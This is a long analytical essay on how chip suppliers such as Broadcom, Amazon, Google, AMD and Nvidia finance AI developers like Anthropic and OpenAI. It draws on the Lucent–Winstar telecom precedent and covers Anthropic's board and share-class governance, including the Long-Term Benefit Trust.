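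Minimum payments can also be renegotiated. AMD and GlobalFoundries changed theirs whenever the old terms stopped making sense, even though AMD had no simple right to leave. An AI developer that wanted to stop a large training run could likewise try paying its supplier to accept a smaller order. The supplier would be most willing if it could rent the chips to someone else. GlobalFoundries could not easily find other customers for a factory set up for AMD's processors.

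How easily a company can afford such a change depends on its finances at the time. Intel bought out Apollo after its business had improved and it could raise the money. AMD was already struggling when it had to pay for unwanted wafers, and it needed extra time to pay. A developer that pauses a model while its sales are strong could probably absorb a similar charge, but one that is already short of cash might have to keep the model running.

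## Suppliers that lend to and invest in developers

ASML's customers paid it to develop machines. In AI, suppliers usually finance their customers instead, by lending to developers or buying their shares, and the developers buy the suppliers' products. Such vendor financing is an old practice. Car makers, for example, often lend customers the money to buy a car.

Unlike a car maker, which has millions of customers, an AI supplier may have only a handful. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, and Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

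### Round the loop

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the $10 billion on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. That cost is realistic, since Broadcom (2026) reported direct costs of about 30 per cent of its chip revenue in the quarter to May 2026.

The chip maker now has its $10 billion back. It has spent $3 billion, reports $10 billion of revenue and owns $10 billion of shares in the developer. The developer has its chips, and its earlier shareholders own a smaller part of the company. The sale is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary one because the buyer paid with the seller's money.

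The chip maker's profit depends on what happens to the developer.

| Illustrative result for the chip maker | Cash sale to another customer | Financed sale, shares double | Financed sale, developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the chips | $3bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| Cash received, minus cash invested | $10bn | – | – |
| Final value of the shares | – | $20bn | – |
| Gain or loss | +$7bn | +$17bn | −$3bn |

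If nobody else wanted the chips, the chip maker risks only the $3 billion it spent making them. If another customer would have paid cash, it also gives up a guaranteed $7 billion profit. Vendor financing therefore costs a supplier least when it has chips it cannot otherwise sell, and most during a shortage.

Suppliers have offered financing even during a shortage, partly because they compete with each other. The analyst Jay Goldberg told Reuters that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its own resources to financing and that Broadcom had to follow. Customers have also pushed for it. Broadcom told investors that its largest customers had made greater demands over prices and contract terms, such as asking to lease chips or requiring Broadcom to buy whole racks of equipment and lease them out. If that is right, some of this financing reflects the developers' bargaining power, because they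 persuaded a supplier to take on a cost that buyers normally carry.

### When the loop adds capacity

Vendor financing adds capacity if it leads to chips or data centres that nobody would have built otherwise. The data centres for some of Anthropic's chips are a likely example. Epoch AI reports that five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will house the chips. Google has promised support if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Without that promise, lenders would probably have lent less or charged more.

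When a developer could have paid for the same chips with other money, the financing mainly changes who loses if the developer fails. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share offering, so it could have paid for many of Broadcom's chips itself. Using Broadcom's money lets it keep that cash and perhaps order more compute elsewhere, so the financing may still affect capacity indirectly.

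Shortages limit the effect of supplier financing. TSMC made about 95 per cent of the wafers that Broadcom's manufacturers produced in the first half of its 2026 financial year. If TSMC's factories are full, a loan can move one developer up the queue but cannot increase the supply of chips until TSMC expands. Large orders may persuade TSMC to expand, and Broadcom had already promised to buy about $128 billion of goods, mainly inventory, in its financial years 2027 and 2028.

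### Broadcom's notes

The $42 billion is in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic and Broadcom's agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. Rijo explains that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the quarterly fees that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom for leased equipment, and can never draw the money in cash.

When a payment falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note instead of cash, which leaves Anthropic with more cash for now but more debt to Broadcom. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay over five years. Anthropic cannot use them to rent Nvidia chips or hire safety researchers, but they free up cash that it could spend on either.

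A note issued in normal conditions carries interest of 9 per cent a year. The rate is 13 per cent for a note issued during a "Breach Period", which presumably means a time when Anthropic is failing to meet some of its obligations. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it, so it then owes interest on the interest. After *n* quarters, a debt of *P* at a yearly rate *r* grows to

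*P* × (1 + *r*/4)ⁿ

For a note of $1 billion, this gives:

| Amount owed after | At 9% | At 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09bn | $1.14bn |
| 2 years | $1.19bn | $1.29bn |
| 3 years | $1.31bn | $1.47bn |
| 4 years | $1.43bn | $1.67bn |
| 5 years | $1.56bn | $1.90bn |

Anthropic would issue the notes gradually, as rent fell due. If it used all $42 billion in twenty equal quarterly notes and repaid nothing, it would owe about $52.3 billion after five years at 9 per cent, or $57.9 billion if every note carried 13 per cent. A breach that lasted all five years would therefore add only about $5.6 billion in interest.

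Anthropic may never need the notes. It told investors that it expected to issue none before its listing, and with well over $200 billion in cash it has little reason to borrow at 9 per cent. The agreement is more useful as insurance against a bad year, though it might not help in a very bad one, because Anthropic warned that some defaults would limit its ability to use the notes for rent.

Broadcom can also bring in another company to provide the financing. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its financing agreements, so outsiders can't easily work out how many shares its lenders could receive.

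### Funding from Google, Amazon and AMD

Suppliers often divide promised funding into milestone tranches, which they release only when the developer meets a stated condition. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and used it in full at the listing. Unlike with a milestone, Google alone could decide whether to buy, so Anthropic could not count on the money.

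Amazon's conditions concern compute capacity. In April 2026 it promised to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion tied to milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. As part of the same deal, Anthropic committed to spend more than four times that amount with Amazon over ten years, so it will have to get most of the money from other sources, mainly its customers.

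Anthropic redacted the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. If these milestones depend on how many chips arrive, Amazon has some influence over whether Anthropic reaches them, because Amazon builds the data centres. A construction delay could then hold up both Anthropic's chips and its funding, even if Anthropic was not at fault.

In July 2026, AMD agreed to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of a hardware supply agreement, with the funding linked to the deployment of AMD's chips. It bought $2.5 billion of the shares at Anthropic's listing.

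The supply of chips can also be conditional. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed up for several gigawatts of capacity on Google's chips, starting in 2027. Boardroom Alpha, a service that summarises company filings, describes the expansion as "contingent on success", so Anthropic might receive fewer chips if it grew less than expected.

### Amazon's 12 per cent cap

Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, although its convertible notes carry a 12 per cent ownership limit. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the final prospectus, the limit restricts how many of the notes can turn into shares at any moment. It did not stop Amazon's preferred shares, a separate investment, from becoming ordinary shares when Anthropic listed, which explains most of the difference.

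Amazon's notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into about 1.84 billion shares, or roughly $3.37 a share, while investors in the listing paid $83. Only enough notes for 293 million shares could convert at the listing. Amazon can convert the remaining notes at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic will repay in cash any left at maturity. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6 per cent.

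The 12 per cent cap must use a different share count from the one used to calculate the 14.6 per cent. On that count, Amazon would have held about 12.7 per cent of the outstanding shares even if none of its notes had converted, so the cap would have blocked any conversion, yet some notes did convert. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12 per cent of about 16.1 billion, but Anthropic had 13.2 billion outstanding. The count used for the cap probably also includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

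The cap does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon, because Amazon appears to be able to lift it. The prospectus states that Amazon "has elected not to waive" it. Amazon also has a strong reason to convert its remaining notes eventually, since they represent about $5.2 billion of the original principal but convert into shares worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon is already exposed to the price of those shares, so the 14.6 per cent figure understates how much it would lose if Anthropic did badly.

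### Companies that exist to own chips

Broadcom and Anthropic can both keep the leased chips off their own books by using a special purpose vehicle, a company created to own particular assets and borrow against them. Its lenders rely mainly on the chips and the rent for repayment, and usually have no general claim on the businesses behind it.

In June 2026, Apollo and Broadcom announced a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, by 2028 (Apollo, 2026). The first vehicle was a roughly $35 billion one that Apollo led for Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the vehicle's planned debt as $31 billion of senior notes, supported by Broadcom, and $4.5 billion of junior notes.

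In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a much larger deal, $63 billion of financing for another vehicle. The vehicle will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries due to start in 2027. Broadcom gets paid without waiting years for rent, and the money comes from outside investors.

Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged loans secured by a first lien, or legal claim, on the chips. If the vehicle has to sell the chips, it must repay these loans before any others. Blackstone is the only lender to have committed money to the second-lien loans, which are repaid from whatever is left. Lenders normally charge a higher interest rate for the added risk of not being repaid in full.

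Broadcom also provides "residual value support" equal to the first-lien loans. In such an arrangement, a company guarantees an asset's minimum value and pays the difference if it sells for less. The announcement did not include the size of each loan, so the table below assumes a vehicle that owes $80 to first-lien lenders and $20 to second-lien lenders when the rent stops.

| Chips sell for | First-lien lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays them | Second-lien lenders get |
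|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $80 | – | $10 |
| $50 | $50 | $30 | – |
| $20 | $20 | $60 | – |

The first-lien lenders lose money only if the chips fall in value and Broadcom cannot pay. They have little reason to worry about how Anthropic trains its models, or even about whether AI is a good business. Broadcom takes most of that risk. If AI chips became hard to sell, it would probably have to pay out while its own sales were falling.

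### If Anthropic stops paying

Anthropic never owns these chips. If it stopped paying, the vehicle could let someone else use them, and the lenders could demand a sale. Broadcom's quarterly report describes its arrangement for the June vehicle without naming Anthropic, but the date and amounts match. Broadcom guarantees the customer's lease payments up to $29 billion. Its exposure rises as the racks go into use and falls as the customer pays rent. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

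If Broadcom took over the lease, it would have to pay the rent and look for another tenant. The new tenant would probably use the racks where they stand, because moving more than a gigawatt of equipment to another building would take a long time. Google would be an obvious candidate, since it designed the chips and already has software for them.

The lenders and Broadcom would still have good reasons to negotiate first. The chips lose value every month, and a different tenant might pay less. Broadcom would lose a very large customer as well as the money. A $29 billion loss would equal about eight months of its operating cash flow at the rate in the quarter to May.

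Anthropic would be under pressure as well. It warned investors that certain failures to pay or perform could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately. If the whole $125.2 billion fell due at once, paying it would take about half the cash Anthropic had after the listing. Few other developers could survive that, though Anthropic could. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more in some circumstances.

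These rights give Broadcom and the lenders leverage mainly over a developer that has run out of money. Anthropic would not default just by stopping a training run if it continued to pay its rent. The public descriptions do not define a failure to "perform", but lenders would not normally care whether a tenant used every chip it paid for.

Broadcom could also influence Anthropic even if Anthropic never defaults. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest", and that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could affect how much compute Anthropic can get. When the two negotiate over the next generation of chips, Broadcom will know how much rent Anthropic has postponed.

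### OpenAI's suppliers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would deploy ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The two companies had signed only a letter of intent, which usually does not oblige either side to go through with its plans, but many reports treated the deal as complete. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), Nvidia would have released the money as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, an average of $10 billion at a time.

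Within weeks, Nvidia warned its investors that it and OpenAI might never sign a final agreement on the plan, and it left the deal out of its sales forecast. Talks stalled in January 2026, and some people at Nvidia had doubts about OpenAI's business model. In February Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the larger sum originally planned was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market.

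Nvidia bought ordinary equity for the $30 billion, and the investment did not depend on how many Nvidia systems OpenAI deployed. OpenAI separately made binding commitments to use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI got less money than under the original plan but had more freedom over it. Under that plan, Nvidia's next payment would have been delayed if OpenAI had chosen to build more slowly. Nvidia now has to rely on the purchase commitments, as any other supplier would.

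Amazon contributed $50 billion to the same funding round and SoftBank $30 billion. Amazon said it would pay $15 billion first and the rest once certain conditions were met, but did not list the conditions. SoftBank had earlier made part of another investment conditional on a change to OpenAI's legal structure. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell compute products, supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February. The round closed in March at $122 billion.

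When AMD announced a deal to supply OpenAI with chips in October 2025, it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. The technology journalist James reports that OpenAI has committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. OpenAI earns the right to the shares in stages as it deploys more chips and AMD's share price reaches set levels. This works as a discount for buying in volume, and OpenAI would lose part of it by ordering fewer chips. AMD gets no stake in OpenAI, so it has less interest in OpenAI's decisions than Nvidia or Amazon do.

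### Growth, delivery and conduct

Most of these conditions concern a developer's growth or the delivery of chips. A condition on conduct would instead require the developer, for example, to release models on a schedule or to consult an investor before pausing.

| Funding | Amount | Main condition | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic | $30bn | Revenue targets | Growth |
| Amazon to Anthropic | up to $20bn | Compute capacity | Delivery |
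| AMD to Anthropic | up to $5bn | Deployment of AMD chips | Delivery |
| Broadcom to Anthropic | up to $42bn | Pays only Broadcom's rent | Conduct (spending) |
| Nvidia to OpenAI, 2025 plan | up to $100bn | Deployment of Nvidia systems | Delivery |
| Nvidia to OpenAI, 2026 deal | $30bn | No deployment milestones | – |
| SoftBank to OpenAI, earlier round | part of its investment | Change of legal structure | Conduct (governance) |

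None of the published terms concerns safety. Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors, who read Anthropic's documents closely, report no condition on testing, releasing, restricting or pausing a model. No published term rewards safety either, for example by letting Anthropic miss a revenue target because it held back a dangerous model.

Anthropic would have had trouble legally blacking out a supplier's veto over new models in the contracts it filed. US securities rules allow a company to hide only details that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors, and such a veto would almost certainly be material. There is less reassurance about contracts that Anthropic did not file, and OpenAI has published far fewer of its agreements.

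Funding conditions tied to growth can still affect safety decisions. Suppose a supplier will release $10 billion if a developer's quarterly revenue reaches $20 billion. The developer expects $21 billion if it launches a new model on time, or $19 billion if it spends three more months testing it. The extra testing would cost it $2 billion in sales and also let the supplier hold back the $10 billion. If the developer expected $30 billion from an on-time launch, the same delay would still cost it $2 billion in sales but wouldn't affect the funding.

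Such a target therefore matters most to a developer that is close to missing it. Anthropic has reportedly beaten Google's targets, which suggests that it has some margin, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic blacked out the targets.

The cost also depends on whether the developer can find other funding. Google may defer its funding if Anthropic misses a target, which is less serious than cancelling it. If the developer in the example could borrow the $10 billion elsewhere at 9 per cent for six months, it would pay about $450 million in interest. A developer that could not borrow would be short of $12 billion in that quarter and might cut the testing instead.

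Delivery conditions are less likely to discourage caution, because a developer that delays a launch can still install its chips on time and receive Amazon's or AMD's money as planned. But if a developer paused training for so long that it no longer needed the new chips and asked the supplier to deliver them later, the next part of its funding would also arrive later, just as its revenue from new models was falling behind.

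## A precedent from telecoms: equipment makers that financed their buyers

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent billions of dollars to the carriers that bought it. Many of those carriers went bankrupt, and one bankruptcy led to a trial about how a supplier had used its loans. The trial produced evidence of what that supplier did, whereas published AI contracts only give an idea of what suppliers may do.

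### Building ahead of demand

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, trace the boom to changes in technology and regulation, and date its start to 1997. Fibre-optic cables could carry far more data than older lines, and a 1996 US law let new companies compete with the local telephone monopolies. The new carriers had to build networks before they had many customers, so they relied on demand forecasts that proved badly wrong.

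In Washington, so many carriers dug up the same streets to lay fibre side by side that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches, according to Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Competition pushed prices down while the carriers' debts grew. The bust began in 2000. Noam (2006) puts the industry's accumulated debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion.

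Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* gives its revenue for the 1999 financial year as $38.3 billion. Nortel, a Canadian company, was one of its main rivals.

Lucent told investors that some customers would not consider a bid unless it came with long-term financing. Broadcom has described similar demands from its largest AI customers. But Lucent was also under pressure from Wall Street, which expected its revenue to grow by more than 10 per cent a year. Treasury & Risk (2002) describes how its sales staff responded by ignoring warnings about customers' credit and offering as much Lucent-backed financing as it took to close a deal.

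### The loans and the losses

*CFO* magazine reported that by March 2000 Lucent had promised its customers $7.2 billion of financing, about 19 per cent of its sales in the previous financial year. Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001) and Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001 give the customer financing totals at the peak and a year later.

| Customer financing | Lucent, Sept 2000 | Lucent, Sept 2001 | Nortel, Dec 2000 | Nortel, Dec 2001 |
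|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already drawn | $2.0bn | $3.0bn | $1.1bn | $0.5bn |
| Promised but not drawn | $6.1bn | $2.3bn | $4.1bn | $1.6bn |
| Total | $8.1bn | $5.3bn | $5.2bn | $2.1bn |

Lucent's figures include guarantees of loans from others, and Nortel's drawn amounts leave out money it had already given up hope of recovering.

Customers had drawn only about a quarter of the financing Lucent had promised when its commitments peaked. Over the next year, commitments fell but the drawn amount rose by half, to $3.0 billion. By then Lucent expected to lose most of that money and had set aside $2.1 billion to cover the losses.

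Nortel had relied on passing its customer loans to banks and other lenders, which became much less willing to take them in 2001. Several customers also failed to meet their borrowing conditions that year, and Nortel reduced or withdrew its commitments to them. A customer in trouble could therefore lose its credit line just when it needed the money. Google's promised funding for Anthropic has a similar weakness, since Google can defer part of it if Anthropic's revenue is lower than expected.

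Bad loans caused only a small part of Lucent's losses. Its charges for customer financing were about $2.6 billion over the 2001 and 2002 financial years, while its continuing operations lost $26.0 billion. Most of its lost sales came from carriers, many of them large and solvent, that cut their spending. An AI chip maker could likewise recover every loan and still suffer badly if cloud companies stopped buying.

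The financing also made sales figures hard to interpret. Some equipment makers counted these deals as current revenue and others as future revenue, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. The SEC later accused Lucent of improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 fiscal year, when employees had offered customers undisclosed credits and side agreements to get them to buy.

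### Lucent and Winstar

Winstar was a US carrier building a worldwide data network. *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes the company's dealings with Lucent. The ruling relies on the findings of a bankruptcy judge who heard 39 witnesses over 21 days.

In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line to build its network, secured by nearly all of Winstar's assets. Winstar agreed to buy at least 65 per cent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 per cent after that, or pay a surcharge of up to $3 million a year.

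Lucent was also supposed to build the network, but it lacked some of the skills, so a Winstar subsidiary did the work as Lucent's subcontractor. Winstar borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent, which then paid the subsidiary. Winstar liked how this looked in its accounts, but the arrangement let Lucent pressure Winstar by refusing to pay the subsidiary as well as refusing to lend.

For a while Winstar had other sources of money. In May 2000 it borrowed $1.15 billion from a group of banks and used this and other funds to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent gave up its claim on Winstar's assets in general, but the two companies signed a new $2 billion credit line, of which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time. Three of its conditions became important later:

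- Winstar could not spend more than $1.3 billion a year on equipment and construction.
- If Winstar owed more than $500 million, Lucent could serve a "refinance notice". The bankruptcy judge thought that such a notice would amount to a financial death sentence.
- If Winstar's banks lent it more, Winstar had to use the extra money to repay Lucent.

Lucent wanted to report high revenue every quarter, and Winstar's purchases helped. In the last month of a quarter, Winstar bought on average eight times as much Lucent equipment as in other months, and some of it never left Lucent's warehouse.

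In September 2000 Lucent was short of its revenue target and refused to pay about $65 million for the subsidiary's work. Winstar threatened to drop a software purchase that Lucent was counting on, and Lucent then agreed to pay. Winstar bought the software for $135 million, although less than $20 million of it was of any value to Winstar. Lucent had first proposed a $25 million deal, which grew to about five times that size in less than nine days. One Winstar executive wrote, "There is not much I can give them that we really need." Lucent funded most of the purchase itself, through credits that Winstar received before it had to pay.

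These purchases from Lucent pushed Winstar over the $500 million threshold, which gave Lucent the right to serve the notice. Lucent waited because other investors would have learned from it how weak Winstar was.

Siemens, one of Lucent's competitors, agreed in November 2000 to lend Winstar $200 million through the bank loan. Winstar asked Lucent to let it keep all of the money, or at least half. Lucent replied with a list of demands and then threatened to stop lending. On 7 December Winstar received the Siemens loan and sent Lucent $188.2 million the same day. Private investors put $270 million into Winstar that day, without the warning that a refinance notice would have given them.

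In March 2001 Lucent refused to pay another $62 million or so for the subsidiary's work. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April.

### Why the court treated Lucent as an insider

US law lets the trustee of a bankrupt company recover certain payments that the company made to one creditor at the expense of the others. The trustee can usually go back only 90 days before the bankruptcy, or a year if the creditor was an "insider". Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million 132 days before it filed, so the trustee could recover the money only if Lucent was an insider.

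The law's list of insiders includes directors, officers and anyone "in control" of the company. Lucent argued that a creditor counted only if it ran the company from day to day. The appeals court agreed that a person "in control" must have actual control or something very close to it, but said the list is not exhaustive. The list also includes people who may control nothing, such as directors' relatives. The judges held that a creditor without actual control can be an insider if it has a close relationship with the company and the two do not deal at arm's length, as independent parties each looking after their own interests.

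Lucent said it had only driven a hard bargain and used its rights under the contracts. The judges compared its conduct with that of a bank that had demanded a mortgage from a roofing company and could have shut the company down if it refused. Another court had decided that the bank did not control the company, because lenders ordinarily use such pressure to get their money back. Lucent had gone further by making Winstar buy things it did not need so that Lucent's revenue would look better.

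The appeals court accepted that some facts might suggest Lucent lacked actual control over Winstar. Lucent had paid for more of its competitors' equipment than it had to, and it never charged Winstar the surcharges. Winstar was able to look for a new partner in Siemens, and its executives sometimes helped Lucent willingly. But the court found that Lucent had come to dominate the relationship by the time of the payment.

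Lucent's leverage came from Winstar's need for the next loan and the next payment to its subsidiary. The judges did not rely on any shares or board seats. Winstar's managers still made the decisions, but they could have lost the company by refusing Lucent. Their position weakened greatly during 2000 as Winstar ran out of money, although Lucent's contractual rights changed little after May.

The court ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million and upheld the award of about $62 million for the unpaid work. It also placed Lucent's other claims, worth roughly $900 million in total, behind those of the other creditors.

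This ruling could make AI suppliers more careful. A supplier that insisted on its rent would probably be safe, but one that used a loan to make a struggling developer order unnecessary chips might have to return money if the developer went bankrupt. However, the ruling protects creditors, and it came nearly eight years after Winstar's bankruptcy. If a supplier pressured a developer into releasing a dangerous model, a ruling like this would come far too late to help the public.

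### Who took over the failed carriers

The theory of contingent control predicts that control passes to creditors when a company cannot pay its debts. In telecoms, often either the lenders became owners or someone with new money bought the network cheaply.

McLeodUSA and Global Crossing filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy within days of each other in January 2002. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. McLeodUSA wanted to eliminate $3 billion of debt, according to Computerworld's *Networking industry braces for aftershocks*. Singapore's ST Telemedia later bought 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing for $250 million, and creditors received the rest of the company.

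WorldCom, a much larger carrier, went bankrupt in July 2002. Its bondholders exchanged most of their debt for shares and became the main owners of the reorganised company, MCI. Lucent and Nortel, which had supplied equipment on credit, were also among WorldCom's major creditors, and the Los Angeles Times expected that much of what they were owed would never be repaid. Being owed a lot of money did not guarantee an equipment maker much say in the reorganisation.

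Lucent had almost finished building a mobile network for One.Tel, an Australian carrier, when One.Tel collapsed in May 2001. The liquidator agreed that Lucent owned the network, but Lucent was not a phone company, so it had to find someone to use or buy it. Broadcom would have the same problem if it had to take over the lease on Anthropic's chips.

Winstar's creditors did badly. The bankruptcy judge's findings suggest that its assets were worth about $3 billion in December 2000. A year later the telecoms company IDT bought its main business for about $42.5 million. According to Caslon, the OECD estimated that US companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. The new owners could therefore make money while charging prices that would have ruined the original builders.

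A similar collapse could affect even an AI developer that stayed solvent. If the company that owned its data centre went bankrupt, a new owner might want different terms. If the developer itself failed, its creditors or a buyer would probably decide what to do with its models, and might have no interest in its safety policies. Some of its researchers would leave, so the models might be the most valuable thing left to sell.

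### How close the parallel is

Tunguz compares Nvidia's financing of its customers with Lucent's and Nortel's. He counts 47 US local carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and attributes the failures to $60 billion of overbuilding, a market crowded with identical business models, and a sudden loss of funding.

There is little sign of overbuilding so far. Developers are short of chips, whereas the telecoms carriers had laid duplicate cables in the same streets. But telecoms forecasters were wrong about their market only a few years ahead, and today's chip shortage is weak evidence of demand in 2035, when some of Anthropic's contracts will still be running.

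AI developers also have far more revenue than most of the failed carriers ever did, and Anthropic's operations already generate cash. OpenAI is less secure because it still relies on investors' money. The carriers were more like small data-centre companies such as Nscale, many of which have little revenue and borrow to build for a few AI customers.

The evidence on funding is mixed. In the same month that Elon Musk claimed debt markets had almost closed to these companies, Broadcom supported the $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips. Lenders may have become more selective but still be willing to lend when a strong company backs the loan.

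| | Telecoms around 2000 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' income | Little revenue at many new carriers | Large revenue at the leading developers, very little at some data-centre companies |
| Capacity | Duplicate networks | Shortage of chips |
| Suppliers' finances | Lucent's operations used $0.7bn of cash in its 2000 financial year | Broadcom's operations generate more than $40bn a year |
| Who holds the loans | Equipment makers, once banks stopped taking them | Mainly outside lenders in the largest deals, with suppliers' guarantees |
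| Useful life | Decades for fibre | Decades for buildings, perhaps five years for chips |

Today's largest suppliers could survive losses that would have crippled Lucent, which was lending money that its business did not generate, even in a boom year. If Anthropic used all $42 billion of Broadcom's notes and repaid nothing, Broadcom would lose about one year of operating cash flow. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also pay for much of their construction from their other businesses. Oracle cannot yet do this, and it depends heavily on OpenAI.

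The short lifespan of chips makes the AI case worse for lenders. Unused fibre could still be worth something to a buyer years later. A data centre's buildings and power connections will also keep some of their value, but most of the money goes into equipment that loses its value within a few years, even if a legal dispute keeps it idle. Lenders would therefore have a strong reason to find a new tenant quickly or let the existing one pay less.

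Lucent could coerce Winstar because Winstar had no other source of money. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so Broadcom could not coerce it by threatening to stop lending. A chip maker might be able to coerce a small cloud company that depended on its credit. The warning signs would probably be similar to those at Winstar, such as orders that bunch up at the end of the supplier's quarter or chips that the buyer has paid for but not installed.

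## Who holds the votes and appoints the boards

Lucent came to dominate Winstar without a vote or a board seat. Votes and seats still matter, because an AI developer's directors hire and dismiss its chief executive, who usually decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, suppliers own large stakes but have almost no say in choosing the directors.

### Public benefit corporations

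Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, which can make profits for their shareholders but also name a public purpose in their charters. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading.

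The directors have to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. They can turn down a profitable release for safety reasons without breaching their duties, and they could probably also approve a risky one. Delaware law does not fix how much weight each interest gets, and its courts generally defer to directors who were well informed, had nothing personal to gain and did not act absurdly.

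Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Amazon could sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting investors, but a person harmed by a Claude model could not use this rule to sue them for neglecting the public and would have to rely on other laws.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped the status by May 2024.

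### Anthropic's five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
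| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most questions that shareholders decide. The founders win it whenever they agree, and new shares cannot dilute their 50.1 per cent. If there is no majority among the founders, their company splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

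When Anthropic first filed its prospectus, each founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares, which carry their own votes. Together the founders held about 1.7 billion of these shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2 per cent of Anthropic but still a majority of the general vote.

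Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, which would make them a powerful block in a company with one vote per share. But they hold Class N shares, which carry votes only in unusual cases, such as a change to the charter that would harm the rights of that class in particular. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would turn into Class A, so the buyer would gain votes that Amazon cannot get by keeping them. A supplier that bought Class A shares on the stock market would only join the 49.9 per cent.

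### The trust that elects the majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove Anthropic's Class T directors, who hold four of the seven board seats. Its power has grown since 2023, when it elected one of five directors and was due to elect three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust's lawyers described that arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

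The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a careless trustee. Anthropic's trust is instead a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage to achieve a stated aim. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company chose this design to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Zinner reports that a majority of the trustees appoints new ones to one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

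The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally reserve such committees for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

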